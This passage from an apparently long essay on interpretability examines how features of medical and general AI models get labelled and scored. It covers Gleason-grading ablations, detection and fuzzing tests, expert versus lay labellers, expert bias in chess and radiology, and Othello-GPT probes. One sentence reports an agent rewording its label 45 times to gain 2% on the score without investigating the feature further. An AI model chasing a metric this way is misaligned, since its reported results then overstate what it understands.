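Some labels in the paper's own illustrations also look too narrow. A feature labelled "pandemic impact" was active on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life and on a passage answering it, neither of which mentions a pandemic. The feature may respond to the impact of illness in general, and its top examples may just happen to be about COVID-19. Another feature, labelled "venous thromboembolism prevention", was active on a question about preventing aneurysms of the aorta. Venous thromboembolism involves blood clots in the veins, whereas an aneurysm is a bulge in a vessel wall, and the aorta is an artery.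 A reader needs some medical knowledge to notice this second mismatch, but not the first.

Medical knowledge also helps explain a search result, even when the feature labels can be read without training. One query was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. Of the four features that most separated the two passages, "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the acne passage, and only "infant health" favoured the right one. The right passage never used the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". It recommended checking blood fats and liver function every three months, and it takes some medical training to recognise this as laboratory monitoring and see why the ranking is wrong.

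### Removing the named features

The Gleason study by Zafeiriou and colleagues goes furthest in testing whether a network uses what the experts named. The Gleason system grades prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands. In pattern 3, the glands are still well formed. Pattern 4 includes fused glands and cribriform glands, which have sieve-like holes. In pattern 5, the cells form cords or solid groups, or the tumour contains areas of dead cells called comedonecrosis.

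The names came from pathologists' outlines of nine such structures on 1,015 small samples of tissue. The researchers used 812 of the samples to match features to structures. For each small square of tissue, they used the autoencoder's features to predict what fraction of a panel of three pathologists had marked it as, say, cribriform. Every feature had an adjustable gate for each structure, and training penalised open gates, so each structure ended up with only a few features. The researchers named a feature after a structure if its gate for that structure stayed more than half open.

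The researchers adjusted the autoencoder itself during this matching, so the features shifted to fit the names. The study is therefore poor evidence that a network's features naturally match the pathologists' vocabulary. It is better evidence that the model's activity contained the information behind that vocabulary, and that a grading network can use it in this form.

The names fit new tissue fairly well. In biopsies from another hospital, without further training, the summed activity of the 24 cribriform features was higher for a patch with cribriform glands than for one without about 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also repeated the matching several times, in some cases with an autoencoder trained from scratch. For five of the six structures they ended up using, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, even though the features can differ from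 one autoencoder to the next.

Individual names are less secure. On 203 samples that the researchers had held back, they checked which structure each feature tracked most closely:

| Structure | Features with this name | Features that track it more closely than any other structure |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 10 |
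| Cords | 15 | 14 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 1 |

The rows add up to more than 69 because some features have more than one name. Solid groups and comedonecrosis share most of their features with cords because the pathologists often outlined these structures in the same places.

In the ablation, the network lost 98% of its predictions of pattern 3, 49% of pattern 4 and 90% of pattern 5. In a subset of 100 slides, removing random sets of unnamed features never eliminated more than 15% of the predictions of any pattern, and sometimes increased them. The five comedonecrosis features alone accounted for 65% of the pattern 5 predictions. But four of those five track some other structure more closely than dead cells, so the result doesn't establish that the network relies heavily on dead cells.

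The random sets may also have been too weak a comparison. The researchers matched them to the named sets in size and in how often their features were active, but not in how strongly. The 69 named features make up 3.4% of the dictionary but account for 42% of the total activity on a typical piece of tumour. Setting such strong features to zero changes the network's input a great deal, whatever the features represent. A stricter control would use unnamed features that are just as strongly active in tumour.

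When the researchers removed the features for well-formed glands, predictions of pattern 4 rose by 52% and predictions of pattern 5 by 19%. This result is difficult to explain by the size of the disturbance alone. A pathologist who could no longer see any well-formed glands would also assign a higher pattern.

### What the unnamed features hold

The other 1,979 features account for more than half of the activity in tumour and 88% of it in other tissue. When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed every feature with a pattern 4 name, about half of the pattern 4 predictions remained, so the network must also have been using other evidence for that pattern.

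Part of the explanation is that the grading network also has to recognise healthy glands and connective tissue, which none of the six names covers. Another part is that three of the nine structures the pathologists outlined were too rare to get their own set of features. One of these, the glomeruloid gland, belongs to pattern 4 and contains a tuft of cells that resembles one of the kidney's filters. With more outlines, the same method could presumably name features for it.

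Other unnamed features may respond to staining or to the scanner, as some of those that Le and colleagues found in PLUTO did. There is a hint of this in the results when the researchers tested the system on the same biopsies from three scanners. The named features accounted for 31% of the activity in tumour on one scanner and 38% on the other two. The system's grades also agreed less well with the pathologists' on the scanner with the lower share. But a grading network that read the pathology model directly, without an autoencoder, did even worse on that scanner, so the researchers suspect that the loss arises in the pathology model, before the autoencoder.

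Some unnamed features may instead respond to patterns in prostate tissue that pathologists have no word for, or that they see but don't use for grading. The study couldn't have found these, because its names came from a fixed list of structures. Showing experts the top examples and asking an open question, as the mammogram studies did, at least gives them a chance to describe something new. DeepMiner expresses hope for such discoveries, but it counted a unit as a success if an expert could name a medical phenomenon in it. A unit that responds to a new pattern would tend to fail that test and end up among the 15 influential units that neither expert named, along with units that respond to noise or to several unrelated things.

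Researchers could combine the two approaches by removing unnamed features in small groups, finding the groups on which the surviving pattern 4 predictions depend, and showing pathologists the tissue that activates them most. If the pathologists recognised glomeruloid glands, the list of names would have been too short. If they saw ink or folded tissue, the network would be relying on a shortcut. If they could see that the patches belonged together but had no word for what they shared, it would be worth checking whether the unnamed pattern predicts how patients fare.

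### No generalists for comparison

None of these studies had a group of generalists do the same task as the experts. The results show that experts can recognise many of the features the researchers selected, but not whether other people could too.

Lay readers might also do well with the search system, because Bouchacourt and Brison instructed MedGemma to write in plain language without abbreviations, for example "heart attack" instead of "MI". People can understand a label like "kidney stones" without a medical degree. The passages are harder, since one may discuss urolithiasis without calling it kidney stones, and lay readers would probably miss some of those. Their disadvantage should therefore be largest on technical passages and might vanish on others.

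With images, domain training may or may not lead to better labels. A lay person who doesn't know the word "spiculation" could write "a white blob with spikes", which may pick out the same patches. The mammogram labels that seem to depend most on training are those that distinguish types of calcification. In the prostate samples, a lay person could probably learn to outline sieve-like glands from a few pictures, but might struggle with poorly formed glands. The pathologists' own outlines of poorly formed glands gave the second-weakest match to the features. An interpretability researcher would be no better than a lay person at seeing any of this, but might have noticed that a unit labelled as harmless was pushing the network towards "malignant".

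Cost doesn't explain the omission. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge of interpretability through an online community. They rated whether units and features of a general vision model were interpretable ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No"). Each worked for about two hours at the minimum wage. A similar group could look at the Histoscope panels or the DeepMiner units in an afternoon.

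The search study would be the easiest to extend, because the labels, the passages and the right answers already exist. It would need more than 30 passages, though. If five lay people got 24 right where the medical experts got 27, the difference could easily be due to chance.

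## How labels are scored, and how experts compare with others

Comparing experts' and lay people's labels fairly requires scoring them the same way. Researchers score a label by testing how well it predicts what the feature does. They usually use a language model, called the scorer, to run the test, because a thorough one involves a hundred or more inputs per feature. The score therefore depends on the scorer's knowledge as well as on the label, which complicates any comparison between experts and others.

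### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a rule for sorting inputs into those that activate the feature and those that don't. In their detection test, the scorer reads the label and some short texts, then decides which texts activate the feature at any point. In their fuzzing test, the researchers highlight words in each text, and the scorer decides whether those words activate the feature. When they compared ways of writing labels, they scored each feature's label on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. They drew the activating texts evenly from ten levels of activation strength, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

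Suppose a feature responds to "so" in "so far" and to "to" in "to date", and somebody labels it "the phrase 'so far'". The table shows how a careful scorer would apply this label to ten invented texts. Bold marks the words highlighted for fuzzing.

| Text | Is the feature active? | Scorer's answer in detection | Is the highlight right? | Scorer's answer in fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have sold forty tickets **so** far. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
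| So **far**, nobody has complained. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (wrong) |
| The trial has **so** far enrolled 200 patients. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is her best **score** so far. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| This is his longest book **to** date. | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | No (wrong) |
| The station is too **far** to walk. | No | No | No | No |
| She was **so** tired that she fell asleep. | No | No | No | No |
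| He forgot the **date** of the meeting. | No | No | No | No |
| The soup needs more **salt**. | No | No | No | No |
| They moved house in **March**. | No | No | No | No |

The label scores 90% on detection and 80% on fuzzing. If the label were only "the word 'so'", the scorer would also predict activity in the text about the tired woman. Detection would drop to 80%, but fuzzing would stay at 80% because the scorer would correctly reject the highlighted "far" in the second text. Labels with the right word but the wrong context tend to score comparatively well on fuzzing, which is one reason to use both tests.

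Fuzzing and detection scores both agree moderately well with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues had people rate on a four-point scale how well the labels of 81 features fitted particular texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

A feature can have a high score and still have a misleading label, because researchers usually pick the inactive texts at random, and a random text seldom contains the thing the label describes. If a feature labelled "watermelon" were inactive on half of all mentions of watermelon, its detection score would hardly change. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such features by having a language model write new texts that resembled each feature's examples. Of 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts,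 and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't explain these failures, since human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

### What the scorer has to know

Scoring becomes harder when a label contains a technical term. For example, hobnail cells have a nucleus that bulges into the opening of a gland, so a row of them looks like the studs on the sole of an old boot. They appear in clear cell carcinoma, a type of ovarian cancer, among other places. Suppose a feature in a pathology model responds to these cells, and a pathologist labels it "hobnail cells" while a lay person labels it "bumpy gland edges".

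The scorer gets ten tiles. Five show hobnail cells and activate the feature. The other five don't activate it; three show smooth glands, and two show glands whose lining is bumpy because it is folded. With the pathologist's label, a scorer that can recognise hobnail cells gets all ten right, while one that doesn't know the term has to guess and gets about five right. With the lay person's label, both scorers mark the five active tiles and the two folded glands as active.

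| Label | Scorer knows hobnail cells | Scorer doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| "Hobnail cells" | 10 of 10 | about 5 of 10 |
| "Bumpy gland edges" | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The pathologist's label gets the higher score from one scorer and the lower score from the other, although the feature and both labels are the same. It is the more faithful label because it describes exactly what activates the feature. The low score in the right-hand column measures how informative the label is to that reader. This matters if the label is meant for such readers, but it isn't evidence about the network.

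The numbers are invented, and how often this happens in practice is unclear. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores, but they didn't test whether technical vocabulary was the reason. A large language model's training data probably includes text about hobnail cells, but the model may not recognise them in an image, so the problem is likely to be worse for models of tissue or X-rays than for models of medical text. A labeller can partly avoid it by giving both the technical term and a plain description, as in "hobnail cells (nuclei that bulge into the opening of a gland)".

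### Interpretability researchers against automated labels

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from three sources for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small general language model from Google. The first set came from interpretability researchers using Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where they could try out their own texts and steer the model by turning a feature up or down to see how the output changed. The second came from an agent, a language model with tools for running similar experiments. The third came from Delphi, Paulo and colleagues' automated labelling software, which writes a label from examples without running experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote all the automated labels and did the scoring.

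| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The researchers wrote the best label for only one of the 27 features, while the two automated methods each produced the best label for 13. Guessing would score about 50% on detection, so the researchers' labels seem to have helped the scorer very little.

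Parkhamchuk and Payne think the researchers lost because they added qualifications that made their labels harder for the scorer to use. A feature's strongest activations often suggest a neat pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much messier. The researchers looked at those too and added the qualifications to cover them.

One of their examples is a feature much like the one in the table of ten texts. The researchers described it as responding to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". Their label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

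The longer label's low score seems to reflect how badly Claude Haiku 4.5 applied it. The label's content can't explain this gap, provided both labels were tested on similar texts. Any text containing "so far" fits both labels, so a scorer that applied them literally would give different answers only for texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far". Such texts are uncommon, and if the researchers were right about the feature, the longer label classifies them correctly. It should therefore also have scored about 97%. If half the texts activated the feature, a scorer that raised no false alarms would have had to reject 82% of those to score 59%.

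The embedding scores fit this explanation. A separate model turns the label and each text into lists of numbers, and the label scores well if it is closer to the active texts than to the inactive ones. This test doesn't require interpreting the label's qualifications, and on it the researchers were only 1.6 percentage points behind. But the test is crude, and Paulo and colleagues found that its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.32.

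The researchers trailed the better automated method by the most, about 22 points on the average score, on the five features most closely tied to a single word. On the five most diffuse features, they trailed by about 17 points. This is another hint that they didn't score lower because they misunderstood the features, since misunderstanding should have hurt them most on the diffuse ones.

Detection also doesn't measure how well a label describes a feature's effect on the output. The researchers' label for feature 11, which described it as anticipating a next word related to applications, scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are easier to explain by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues have a separate test for such features. They turn the feature up and measure how well the label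 fits the text the model then writes.

None of this shows that the researchers' labels were better. The researchers wrote their labels to meet five criteria, such as covering weak activations and stating effects on the output, and Parkhamchuk and Payne call the labels better by the same criteria. For feature 7, the researchers' label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. The post calls this label accurate in manual testing but gives no figures. The study also covers only 27 features from one layer of one model.

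The automated labels also had an advantage because the same model wrote and scored them, and it may have worked best with its own phrasing. In one run the agent reworded its label 45 times, trying to raise its score by 2%, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both the agent and Delphi. If rewording alone can raise a score, a lead of a few points is weak evidence of a better understanding of the feature.

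Automated labels also contain errors. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for 50 features by hand and found 19 unsatisfactory. Seven were too narrow or too broad, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the output, three were hard to read, and two were factually wrong. One of the wrong labels described a feature as detecting short pieces of words, but the feature responded to pieces ending in "u".

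A more informative test would have people use each set of labels to predict where the features are active. Even that wouldn't show how pathologists or grandmasters compare with generalists, because anyone who reads English knows what "so far" means, and the researchers' only special knowledge was about networks.

### People who know networks and people who don't

Interpretability papers often use "expert" to mean someone who knows interpretability. Kim and colleagues recruited three "domain experts" to evaluate their tool for diagnosing bad labels. All three had done interpretability research. One had 1.5 years of experience in the field and another had one year. They were generalists in the terms used here, though the features they examined came from a general language model, where training in a specialized field would have been of little use.

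Two older experiments, neither of which used labels, compared people who knew about neural networks with people who didn't. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly activated a unit in a network trained on everyday photographs. These were either photographs or synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more.

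In the first of two experiments by Borowski and colleagues, ten people who knew about this type of network chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs, 82% after seeing synthetic images, and close to 50% without any examples. The second experiment compared ten people with that knowledge and 13 lay people on the same images, covering 80 units. It found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected the more knowledgeable group to do better.

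This doesn't establish that the groups were equally good. With groups of 10 and 13 people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 1.2 standard deviations or more. The task also gave feedback after every choice, and lay participants in particular said it helped them learn new strategies. Such feedback should help lay people catch up, according to Kahneman and Klein's account of how people acquire skill.

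A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made the task harder in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and produced two versions, each with a square patch over a different place. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the unit more. This requires knowing which part of the picture matters, whereas people could often solve the earlier task from a general resemblance.

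The study had 323 crowd workers, but its only experts were the two lead authors, who had designed the task. The workers were right about 60% of the time without example images and between 66% and 68% of the time with them. Always choosing the version in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. The two lead authors did only 1% to 6% better than the workers. Zimmermann and colleagues regard the lead authors' results as an upper limit on what people can achieve, which is reasonable given how well the two knew the task. But two people are too few to represent network experts in general.

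Zimmermann and colleagues also replicated with crowd workers the earlier study's main finding, that photographs help more than synthetic images. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between the two groups. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the original task on a much larger scale, with more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, but all of its more than 1,900 participants were crowd workers. With photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time.

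These experiments suggest that knowing how networks work gives people little advantage in recognising what activates a unit, at least when the examples are everyday photographs. They don't show whether knowing the subject helps, because the lay people could already recognise and name things like dogs' faces.

### Specialist models labelled without specialists

Researchers have labelled thousands of features in medical models without having doctors write any of the labels. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o, a general language model, labelled 99.5% of their autoencoder's 16,384 features, using 50 examples per feature. A language model then scored each label by detection on up to 200 new examples, about half of which activated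 the feature.

Bouzid and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of the scorer's answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5. The researchers treat 0.5 as the score from guessing, which is correct if the scorer answers yes half the time. But a scorer that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. A label vague enough to fit every chest X-ray could therefore score above 0.5. This is a concern here because recall was consistently higher than precision, a sign that the labels were too broad.

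The highest-scoring labels look convincing. A label for the placement or removal of chest tubes scored 0.96, and one for a twisted or calcified aorta scored 0.89. Not all the high-scoring labels were medical. One for the word "however" in findings that may need further investigation scored 0.93. Among the low-scoring labels, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings" was shared by 17 features and scored 0.50. It describes much of what radiologists do when they write reports, so it can't distinguish one feature from another.

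A low score here could result from the labeller's limits. MAIRA-2 reads X-rays as well as text, but GPT-4o received only the text, because earlier studies had questioned how well it reads chest X-rays. GPT-4o therefore could not describe a feature that responds to something in the image that the text doesn't mention. Radiologists could look at the images for a random sample of the 7,500 features that scored below 0.5. If they found clear patterns for many of these features, the automated method would have missed them because it lacked a labeller that can read X-rays.

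Bouzid and colleagues also steered MAIRA-2 with some of its better-labelled features and had a language model judge how the reports changed. Even for the most successful feature, 11.3% of reports changed only in the expected way. About 35% of reports didn't change. When the researchers strengthened a feature labelled as notifying someone of findings by telephone, one report added a collapsed lung and fluid around the other lung.

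Judging such changes takes medical knowledge. Turning up a feature for fluid around the lungs made another report mention the expected fluid, but also a partly collapsed area of lung. The language model counted the second change against the label. Bouzid and colleagues point out that the two conditions often occur together, so a model that has learned about one may well mention the other. A judge without medical training would have no reason to treat this report differently from the one with the telephone call.

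For CT and MRI scans, Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma, which reads images and text, label 100 features from each of two vision models, a medical one called BiomedParse and a general one called DINOv3. MedGemma saw five images per feature and details such as the type of scan, the body part and the patient's age and sex. In a separate run, it saw the images again and had to pick the right label from five. It ranked the right label first for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

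This was a much easier test than detection. MedGemma judged each label on the same five images it had used to write it, so a label that fitted only those images would have passed. The four wrong labels came from other features picked at random, and a scan of the abdomen is easy to tell from a scan of the knee. Wesp and colleagues also selected the 100 features in each model whose top images most consistently showed the same organs. The scans covered only normal anatomy, so the results don't show whether MedGemma could label a feature for disease. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts "a key next step".

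Automated scores don't distinguish medically interesting features from trivial ones either. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on the activity of general language models processing medical questions and answers, and compared these autoencoders with others trained on general text. A feature labelled "Infectious Mononucleosis" had a perfect F1 score of 1.00, but a feature for the word "often" in one of the general-text autoencoders scored 0.98.

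In O'Neill and colleagues' study, the program labelled one feature "Lapse Feature", and the label scored 0.97. The two examples they give are about a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. A doctor who saw them would probably label the feature "prolapse" instead, meaning that part of the body has slipped out of place. That label would make more medical sense, but the feature may respond to the letters "lapse" wherever they occur. Testing the feature on ten sentences about patients who relapsed would show which label is more faithful.

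### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given domain experts and generalists the same features of a specialist model and scored both groups' labels. Two studies came close, one by Bouchacourt and Brison and the other Histoscope, but in both the experts wrote no labels and no lay people took part.

The hobnail example suggests that pathologists and lay people should each label the features, and that new members of both groups should then use both sets of labels to predict activity on new tiles. A study with a single scorer can't show whether the pathologists' labels help only other pathologists or lay readers too. If they help only pathologists, the labels' advantage depends on terms that lay readers don't know. If they also help lay readers, the pathologists must have noticed something that the lay labellers missed or couldn't describe.

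A study comparing experts with generalists would need to be larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% correct, it would need about 290 independent predictions for each combination of labellers and readers. Predictions about the same feature aren't independent, so the real number would be higher, and adding features would be better than adding tiles for each feature.

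The labellers could also take a test that requires no written labels. In Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the evaluator sees five texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 56 features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For texts that activated the feature most strongly, they were right 78% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

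Paulo and Belrose designed this test because a low detection score can mean either that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. In a comparison of experts and lay people, the test would also separate seeing a pattern from describing it. Both groups could look for the odd tile among five before writing any labels. If lay people found it as often as pathologists but wrote less predictive labels, they would be seeing the pattern without having the words for it, and a short glossary with pictures might close much of the gap. If they couldn't find the odd tile, a glossary probably wouldn't be enough.

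## How expertise can bias a label

A pathologist who easily finds the odd tile may still write a poor label, because training makes some answers come to mind before others. Psychologists have looked for such drawbacks of expertise mainly in chess players and radiologists, who solved chess problems or searched scans rather than labelling features. Each result needs to be compared with how less skilled people did on the same task, because a mistake that everyone makes is not evidence against experts.

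### A familiar answer that blocks a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring out water with jugs. One method solved the first five. More than 80% of participants kept using it on two more puzzles that had a shorter solution. Then 64% failed to solve a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

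Luchins's participants had only a few minutes of practice. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in people with years of practice. They asked 34 strong chess players to find the quickest win in a position with two solutions. One was the smothered mate, a five-move win using a queen sacrifice that every young player learns. The other was a less familiar win in three moves. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Another 24 players, of average to good strength, saw only this second position.

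| Players | Standard deviations above the average rated player | Found the shorter win when both worked | Found it when the smothered mate didn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

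With the smothered mate available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. Masters did about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters did no better than average players. The familiar solution lowered each group's performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap so large that the weaker player almost never wins. The groups were small (18% is two masters out of 11), but Bilalić and colleagues found a similar drop with four more ordinary positions.

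All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a quicker win. Those who missed it searched for about as long as those who found it, typically 8 or 9 seconds compared with 7 to 10. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eyes of candidate masters in this position. The players said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. In a later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić and colleagues describe a circle in which the first idea directs a person's attention to whatever supports it, and what the person then sees confirms the idea.

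Suppose feature 811 from the lung example responds to any fine black grain. A pathologist looks at the top ten tiles, thinks "anthracotic macrophages", and checks whether another description would fit better. If the pathologist checks the way the chess players did, they will look again at the large cells around the granules and hardly look at the few grains lying loose in a corner. The label accounts for most of what is in the tiles, so the pathologist has no obvious reason to keep looking.

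We couldn't rely much on the pathologist's assurance that they had considered other descriptions, either. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other strong players and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. The players guessed 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters found it.

Bilalić and colleagues found that the effect shrank as skill rose, and they recommend more expertise as the remedy. But even the best players were still susceptible. Under the curve that the researchers fitted to their results, an average grandmaster has a 64% chance of finding the shorter win, and all six grandmasters would find it only about one time in 15. In another experiment, the right plan looked wrong because it had been a mistake in a nearly identical position a few minutes earlier. Four of five grandmasters found it, and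 none of the seven weaker players did, although all 12 specialised in that line of play.

It's also unclear what would make a pathologist equivalent to a grandmaster. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best players probably succeeded because they knew the rarer solution well enough to recall it within seconds. Decades of diagnosis will make rare diseases easier to recall, but may not help much with recalling an answer like "black grains of any kind, including ink", which no diagnosis has ever required.

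In the chess results, experts lost part of their advantage over weaker players but did no worse than them. Several players ranked below candidate master tried the position with both solutions, and all missed the shorter win. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) compared 17 experts with 17 unrated club players. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move in a position where it was good but not the best.

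Distraction could hurt experts more in labelling than in chess. Finding the better chess move takes skill, so weak players miss it even without a distraction, but the better label may be as simple as "black specks", which anyone can write.

Sheridan and Reingold also used three positions in which the familiar-looking move was a blunder. Some club players chose it, but no expert did. Experts apparently drop a familiar answer when they can see it fail, so it may help to show the labeller examples where the familiar label fails. For feature 811, such examples could be tiles with carbon-filled macrophages that don't activate the feature, or tiles with loose grains that do.

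The order of the work may matter too. Experts who first saw the position with two solutions took 78 seconds to find the shorter win in the position with the bishop moved. Equally strong players who started with that position took 37 seconds. A pathologist who reads a language model's label before looking at the tiles may be slower to find a better one, so pathologists who check automated labels should probably write their own first.

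### Missing what nobody asked about

A labeller can also overlook something in plain view. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. Each radiologist read five scans of 100 to 500 images, with about ten nodules per scan, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

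Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible while attending to something else. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so a radiologist searching for nodules had a reason to ignore dark shapes.

Drew and his co-authors also gave the task to people without medical training, and the radiologists did better, though people often cite the study as showing a weakness of experts. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* cites the comparison as a sign that experience at least partly protects against inattentional blindness. It describes a similar result from the best-known gorilla experiment, in which viewers count basketball passes in a film while someone in a gorilla suit walks through the game. Viewers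 who had played basketball for more than ten years noticed the gorilla more often than novices did.

Other experiments are less favourable to experts. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in one of the prints that professional fingerprint analysts and novices were comparing. When the gorilla was large, the analysts were more likely than the novices to miss it. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 earlier studies with 1,153 participants in total. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The odds of missing it were 1.33 times as high for novices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with an advantage for experts, no difference, or a small disadvantage. The results did not differ notably when the object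 was related to the experts' field.

So expertise doesn't seem to cause the blindness, but it doesn't reliably prevent it either. Robson and Tangen go further and treat the analysts' misses as part of their skill, because good analysts filter out what doesn't matter to the comparison. A writer for National Geographic defended the radiologists similarly. This is a good defence of people searching for nodules, since missing a gorilla harms no patient. It's less reassuring for labelling, because the feature may respond to something irrelevant to medicine.

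Ten tiles might all show tumour glands and also have a thin line of green ink along one edge, where a technician marked the border of the tissue that the surgeon removed. A pathologist looking for disease may write "tumour glands" when the feature responds to the ink. The gorilla experiments give no reason to expect a lay person with the same instructions to do better, because the untrained observers were also searching for nodules, but they do give a reason to be careful with the instructions. The survey in the first mammogram study asked how each unit related to breast cancer, which could easily have turned an open question into a search for cancer. A safer survey would first ask what the images share, including anything that isn't tissue, and ask about disease only after the labeller has answered.

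The ink should be easier to notice than the gorilla, which appeared in five images out of hundreds. The ink is in every tile, and the labeller can compare the tiles for as long as necessary. However, *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to notice others in the same image. The review doesn't count all such misses as inattentional blindness, but they can still make a label worse.

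Researchers could measure this bias by adding the same faint ink line to ten unrelated tumour tiles and mixing this set in with the top tiles of real features. Because they know the ten tiles share the ink line, they could count how many pathologists, lay people and interpretability researchers mention it. They could also give half of each group the cancer question first, to see how much the instructions contribute to the bias.

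### Black and white, or mine and yours

A labeller who notices everything in the examples still has to describe it in some vocabulary, and the model may use different categories. The clearest case comes from Othello, a board game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

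Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, now known as Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The model was given only the names of the squares, yet nearly all the moves it produced were legal. To find out whether it kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, did worse than non-linear ones, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, so the model seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

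Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can recover the state of the Othello board if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move.

A simplified example shows why the vocabulary made such a difference. Suppose the activations contain two numbers for an occupied square. The number $m$ is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and $t$ is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe for colour computes the score

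$$s = w_m m + w_t t + b,$$

which should be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. There are four cases:

| Disc | Player about to move | $m$ | $t$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | $b + w_m + w_t$ |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | $b - w_m - w_t$ |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | $b - w_m + w_t$ |
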